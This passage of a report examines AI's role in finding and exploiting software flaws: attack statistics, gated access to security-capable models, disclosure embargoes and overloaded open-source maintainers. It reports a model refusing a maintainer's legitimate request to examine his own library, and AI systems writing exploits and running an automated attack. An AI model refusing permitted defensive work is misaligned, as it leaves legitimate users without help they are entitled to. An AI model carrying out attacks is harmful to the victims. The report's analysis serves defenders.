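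Google has not named the criminals, the tool or the model, or said whether anyone used the exploit successfully before the patch. Outsiders can't examine the script, and Google sells AI models and security services. None of this makes the account unlikely, but SiliconANGLE's description of it as the first "confirmed" case is stronger than Google's wording.

### What counts as an AI attack

AI can contribute to an attack by finding the flaw, writing the exploit or carrying out the attack. In VulnCheck's 14 cases, researchers found the flaws with AI and attackers then exploited them, perhaps without AI. In the May case, a model probably wrote the exploit, and a model may also have found the flaw.

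In November Google reported an attack that a model carried out. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that operated without human help and put speed ahead of stealth, leaving conspicuous traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system exploited flaws that already had patches. VulnCheck would count an attack like this as the exploitation of ordinary known flaws, and would add it to the AI total only if a researcher had originally found one of the flaws with AI.

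Google's May report gives another example of activity that such statistics miss. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploit code. If the group later used one of those exploits, a victim would probably see no sign that AI had been involved.

The style of an exploit is also becoming less useful as evidence that the attacker used a model. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025, and much of the growth over the previous year came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. An attacker who copies a working example will leave signs of AI authorship without having used a model, and one who does use a model may leave none by asking it to omit comments and help menus.

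### Why there have been so few

Attackers may have used few AI-credited flaws because defenders patched them first. Coordinated disclosure is meant to make this happen, and it probably explains some of the low number. It can't be the whole explanation, because many organisations patch slowly. Exploiting a vulnerability was still the most common way to begin a breach in Verizon's 2026 report, at 31%, according to Tenable. Honeypots also record attempts whether or not real victims have patched, so quick patching lowers their counts only if it discourages attackers from trying.

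Internet scans could test this explanation. VulnCheck already searches for machines that are still vulnerable to flaws that attackers have used, and it could do the same for the AI-credited flaws that attackers haven't used. If very few machines were still vulnerable a month after disclosure, patching would be a plausible reason for the lack of attacks. If thousands were still vulnerable and nobody was attacking them, attackers must be slow, uninterested or unable to exploit the flaws.

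To find out whether attackers are just slow, researchers would have to follow the same flaws for longer. They could take all the AI-credited CVEs from one month and match each with a CVE from that month that is not credited to AI, of similar severity and in similar software. After a year, they could compare how many in each group attackers had used. This would also fix the problem with VulnCheck's 1.4%, because the flaws in both groups would be the same age.

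Some attacks go unseen. VulnCheck's decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed just 12 of those 61. Google Cloud warns that its count of zero-days may be incomplete. The overlap between observers' lists gives a rough idea of how much they miss. If one company sees attacks on 100 flaws, another sees attacks on 80, and 40 flaws are on both lists, then the second company has seen 40% of what the first saw. If it has also seen 40% of all exploited flaws, the true total is about 200, and both companies have missed about 60. The method assumes that the companies watch independently. If both run similar decoys, they will miss the same targeted attacks and the estimate will be too low.

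Attackers may also be using AI to exploit flaws in cases where nobody has reported its role, as the November attack and the requests from APT45 suggest. Companies that run models could check for this by comparing activity on the accounts they ban for misuse with the CVEs that attackers later exploit. This would give only a minimum count, because the companies can't see what people do with open-weight models on private computers. Investigators could also record separately whether AI found the flaw, wrote the exploit or ran the attack, and how sure they are of each.

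A rise in exploited flaws also doesn't reliably show that attackers are using AI more. VulnCheck links much of the growth since 2024 to companies that began issuing CVE identifiers for WordPress plugins on a large scale. VulnCheck itself issued the identifiers for 34 of the 495 flaws in its latest count. Attackers may have been exploiting such flaws for years before anyone gave them identifiers.

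A more specific test would compare when attacks begin with when exploit code is published. Attackers who can make their own exploits with a model don't have to wait for somebody to publish one. If AI is behind the growth in attacks on newly patched flaws, a rising share of those attacks should begin before any working exploit is public, and the rise should be greatest among criminals who previously depended on published code.

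## Rules for disclosure and for access to capable models

AI companies restrict who can use their models for offensive security work, so that defenders benefit first. People who find a flaw keep it secret while its maintainer writes a fix, and since September 2026 manufacturers have had to tell European authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. These rules are all meant to give defenders more time, which helps only if somebody uses it to fix flaws. In 2026 some of the volunteers who do that work stopped handling reports for weeks at a time.

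### Who can use the capable models

A penetration tester and a criminal may ask a model for the same thing, so Anthropic checks who is asking. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, reorganised in October 2026, has three tiers. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic relaxes the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models accordingly.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
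|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

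Nobody needs approval to review code or patch a known flaw. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, but it doesn't explain the government's role. The programme therefore gives no evidence about whether the government cited cyber capability as a reason for its 2026 restrictions on model releases.

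OpenAI has a similar scheme, Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards.

A lone maintainer with Defense Access can use Claude Mythos 5.2 with some safeguards relaxed. With Daybreak Blue, she gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Even an organisation in the Red tier needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised model.

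Restrictions like these can work on the models they cover. OpenAI's normal filters blocked every exploit attempt that GPT-5.5 made under ExploitGym's standard prompt. They also limit defenders who don't qualify or don't apply, who may have the least help from elsewhere. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent CVE credit must be at least a year old and employ at least two testers with professional certificates.

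In an earlier October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic says it also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the model to other uses or compel access to it. A careful hospital security team could therefore be refused access because of the country it is in. None of these criteria is about national income, but the programme requires a paid plan, and Mythos models cost extra on the Pro plan. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. It gives no figures for refusals by country, so it's hard to say how many defenders the rules exclude.

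Maintainers of small open-source projects can apply for Defense Access as individuals, so these projects have a better case for access than they might expect. The more serious problem is that anyone Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model, and so can an attacker. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind the restricted ones, as Barry estimates, access rules delay attackers by about that long. That delay could still be very useful, but by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

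### Deadlines and sealed findings

CERT/CC normally gives a vendor 45 days before publishing the details of a flaw, and Google's Project Zero gives 90. Anthropic generally follows the 90-day custom, and typically withholds the details for about 45 days after a patch so that users can install it.

Without a deadline, a vendor could ignore a report indefinitely while attackers looked for the same flaw. But disclosing the flaw at the deadline can expose users who have no fix, and a volunteer with forty other reports may not finish one in time. Finders can grant extensions, though these can also let a vendor delay the fix while attackers keep looking.

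Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline for a recent set of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The security company Wiz found the first of them on 19 August with the help of AI models and reported the flaws on 24 August. PHP's team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October. The patches came 58 days after the reports, well within the usual 90-day deadline, but 28 of those days passed before the acknowledgement. Anyone else with similar models might have found the flaws in the meantime. A shorter deadline would have helped only if somebody had been free to read the reports sooner.

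Secrecy also makes a finder's claims hard to check. To address this, Anthropic publishes hash commitments in its ledger. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string.

Suppose the researcher who found the thumbnail flaw had published the hash of her report in March. Nobody could have learned anything about the flaw from the hash. Once she published the report itself in June, after the fix, anyone could have calculated its hash, seen that it matched the earlier one, and concluded that she had written this exact report by March.

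Anthropic uses SHA-3-512 to hash a document that includes the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the document's hash and its date. The ledger adds the status and severity once Anthropic sends the report, and the project and type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. An attacker can't confirm a guess about the flaw by hashing it, because the guess would have to match the entire document word for word.

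The sealed ratings also keep Anthropic from quietly correcting the record. If an outside firm later changes its severity rating, the ledger shows the new rating beside the old one.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, or that nobody else found it first. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of thousands of guesses and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by never removing a hash, even when it withdraws a finding or marks it as a duplicate. The date is less reliable because it comes from Anthropic's own website. To rely on it, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time, or has to trust somebody who has one.

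### When a clue is enough

The ledger reveals very little about a flaw before it is fixed. Project Zero took a more open approach in July 2025, when it began naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. The difference may matter more than it used to if Anil Madhavapeddy is right that AI agents can make use of a hint about a flaw.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, describes receiving a private report in August about a flaw in an OCaml library for web software. He posted a fix publicly so that others could review it, expecting to have a week or two before the release. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He had also told an agent roughly what sort of problem to look for in the library,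 and it found several related flaws.

Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes, the periods of secrecy before a fix, no longer protect users, because an agent that knows roughly where to look can work out the details of the vulnerability. An early fix or even a question on a mailing list could give it that clue.

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they seem. Attackers constantly scan public websites for this and other common kinds of flaw, and he doesn't say how many such requests the site received on an ordinary day. His own agent's result is more convincing, although he knew that the library had a flaw, whereas someone following rumours would waste effort on many false ones.

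In the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, which he also cites, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) with their CVE descriptions and one (7%) without them, so the descriptions clearly helped. But a CVE description contains much more information than a rumour. His other examples, two flaws that attackers tried to exploit 9 and 20 hours after an advisory, show how quickly attackers act after disclosure and don't involve leaks during an embargo. His general claim is still plausible, and researchers could measure how much information attackers now need by giving agents progressively vaguer descriptions of the same flaws, in isolated copies of the software, and seeing where the success rate falls.

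Claude Fable refused to examine the maintainer's own library, so he used an open-weight model from DeepSeek instead. The refusal delayed a legitimate maintainer and would not have stopped an attacker. Defense Access might now prevent that delay, but only if he had applied before he needed it.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) sums up his remedy as faster patching and release. Google can do this with Chrome because it sends updates directly to users, but a library's maintainer usually can't, because copies of the library are inside other people's programs. CVE records add another delay. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who says that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE identifier, up from two or three days. The maintainer therefore has to release fixes before scanners that rely on CVE records can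 flag the old version.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, used to lock down its test system while preparing a security release. Nobody could test a fix until the lockdown began, so patches written months earlier would fail their tests at the last minute. According to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts the project, Node.js no longer requires this lockdown for most patches. Only the project's collaborators can now see the test results, so a contributor can write and test a fix on the day a report arrives.

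A more radical option is to fix some flaws in public from the start. Rafael Gonzaga, who works on security releases for Node.js, says that people keep finding the same flaws with widely available AI tools, and questions whether keeping such a flaw private makes anyone safer. One objection is that a public fix also alerts attackers who weren't looking for the flaw. In response, Gonzaga suggests testing the idea and keeping private handling for the flaws that need it.

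Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is paying €115,000 for that test, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*. The team will first write rules for sorting flaws by risk and try them out without changing how anyone handles a report. It will then fix some eligible Node.js flaws publicly and others privately, and compare the time from report to released fix. Software will recommend whether to handle each flaw publicly or privately, but a maintainer will decide. The announced measures include maintainers' effort and accidental early disclosure, but not attacks on the flaws fixed publicly. Such attacks would be the main harm from the policy, though a small trial might not have enough of them to measure anyway.

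### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act (EU Regulation 2024/2847) has required manufacturers to report any flaw that they learn attackers are exploiting in a product they sell in the EU. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident-response team, which normally passes them on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The teams can then warn or protect other users, even before a fix exists.

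The volunteer who maintains the thumbnail library doesn't sell it, so the reporting duty doesn't apply to him. A company that sold photo-editing software containing the library would have to report any attack it learned of that exploited the flaw in its product. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have a lighter duty.

In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the text, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that governments would hold a constantly updated store of unpatched flaws. Spies and criminals would want to steal it, they warned, and intelligence agencies might be tempted to use it. The final law partly addresses these concerns. A national team can delay passing on a report if it has good security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA initially receives only limited information. The store also contains only flaws that somebody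 is already exploiting, so it would be far less valuable to a thief than Anthropic's list of unreported findings.

The objection still has some force, because only one group of attackers may know about a flaw, and a leak would reveal it to everyone else. The 72-hour notification must name the product and describe the general nature of the flaw. Officials could once regard such a summary as fairly harmless without the technical details, but if Madhavapeddy is right, it now needs as much protection as those details.

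The duty has applied for less than three months, too short to judge whether the warnings help. Under the law as adopted in 2024, the provisions on fines, like most of the other requirements, take effect only on 11 December 2027. Small companies will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Maintainers who stopped taking reports

All these rules assume that a maintainer is available to act on a report. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once. He suggests that one report can take two to eight hours.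 At that rate, a batch of 100 would take 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work.

The quality of the reports varies widely. Rclone's maintainer had about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a month, and he says about 75% contained something that needed attention. At Express and Lodash, two JavaScript projects, maintainers reject 70% to 90% of reports. A large number of mostly good reports may be more work for a maintainer than a similar number of bad ones, because the good ones need fixes.

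In June, curl (2026) announced that it would not handle vulnerability reports in July. Its maintainers said they had been under heavy pressure for about four months and needed rest. A participant in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026) thought that announcing the break was a terrible idea because attackers would know when curl would not be fixing flaws. The same person noted that curl planned to release new code only eight days before it stopped taking reports.

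The break seems to have gone well. curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing improvements they had neglected. The CVE Program had warned them that its rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but nobody needed an emergency identifier. When curl reopened on 3 August, the first report arrived half an hour later. According to curl's weekly update (2026), seven had arrived by the end of the week, and only one was a confirmed vulnerability, of low severity.

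This suggests that few serious reports had been waiting, although some finders may have given up or still been checking their results. The maintainers say they would be surprised if attackers had gained anything, but that they can't tell yet. They had promised to keep supporting paying customers during July, and no new ones signed up. They conclude that companies using curl weren't worried, but the companies may not have noticed, or may have been unable to arrange a contract in a few weeks.

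The OpenJS Foundation (2026), the CNA for many JavaScript projects, followed curl's example and paused its CNA work from 17 September to 6 October. It blamed a sharp rise in reports, many of them low-value and written with language models, which a small group of volunteers had to review by hand. The pause also let the volunteers attend a meeting of Node.js contributors. People could still submit reports, but nobody would check them, assign identifiers or publish records until 7 October.

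Unlike curl, the foundation made an exception for critical flaws and flaws under attack. Anyone who knew of one could post an alert in a public chat channel, leaving out sensitive details. This arrangement is sensible for volunteers on holiday, but it has the weakness Madhavapeddy describes, because attackers can learn from even a vague public message that a serious flaw exists.

Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that no emergencies arose, so nobody needed the exception, and that reports were slightly below their usual volume. The team issued no CVE identifiers for three weeks, yet September was its busiest month, with 34 records published before the break began. By 25 October it had published 146 records in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025.

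Three quiet weeks are limited evidence that such breaks are safe. Two weeks after this break ended, maintainers of PHP, GitLab and Node.js all released fixes for critical flaws within days of each other. If that had happened during the break, the volunteers would have had to choose between resting and working. Without planned breaks, though, exhausted maintainers may leave. The OpenJS Foundation has scheduled another break for 18 December to 4 January and says that breaks are now a regular part of its work.

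### What the money pays for

In March, seven large technology companies announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Anthropic's $35 million fund is larger, but it consists of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help a maintainer draft a fix, but they don't pay for the time the maintainer spends checking it.

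Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, are a doubtful use of new money, because models have made flaws easy to find but reviewing them is still slow. Curl ended its bounty programme after too many reports came in. Node.js also stopped paying bounties, but because the outside fund behind them paused and the project had no budget of its own. In September the OpenJS Foundation launched an industry-backed programme that will pay for bounties, CVE coordination and support for maintainers.

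Some projects are trying to reduce the work. Node.js has cut its security release process from 36 steps to 7. It also uses a language model to compare each report with the project's security rules and past vulnerabilities, and to estimate how likely it is to be valid before the release team includes it. This could save many hours, but a low score for a real flaw could delay its repair, so the project would need to check a sample of low-scoring reports by hand.

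The most direct approach is to pay someone to do the work. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, is funding Gascón as a security engineer for the JavaScript projects. He coordinates disclosures, advises maintainers and reviews the quality of patches. The grant runs from June to December 2026, and the foundation hopes that the automation he builds will keep this work going after the grant ends.
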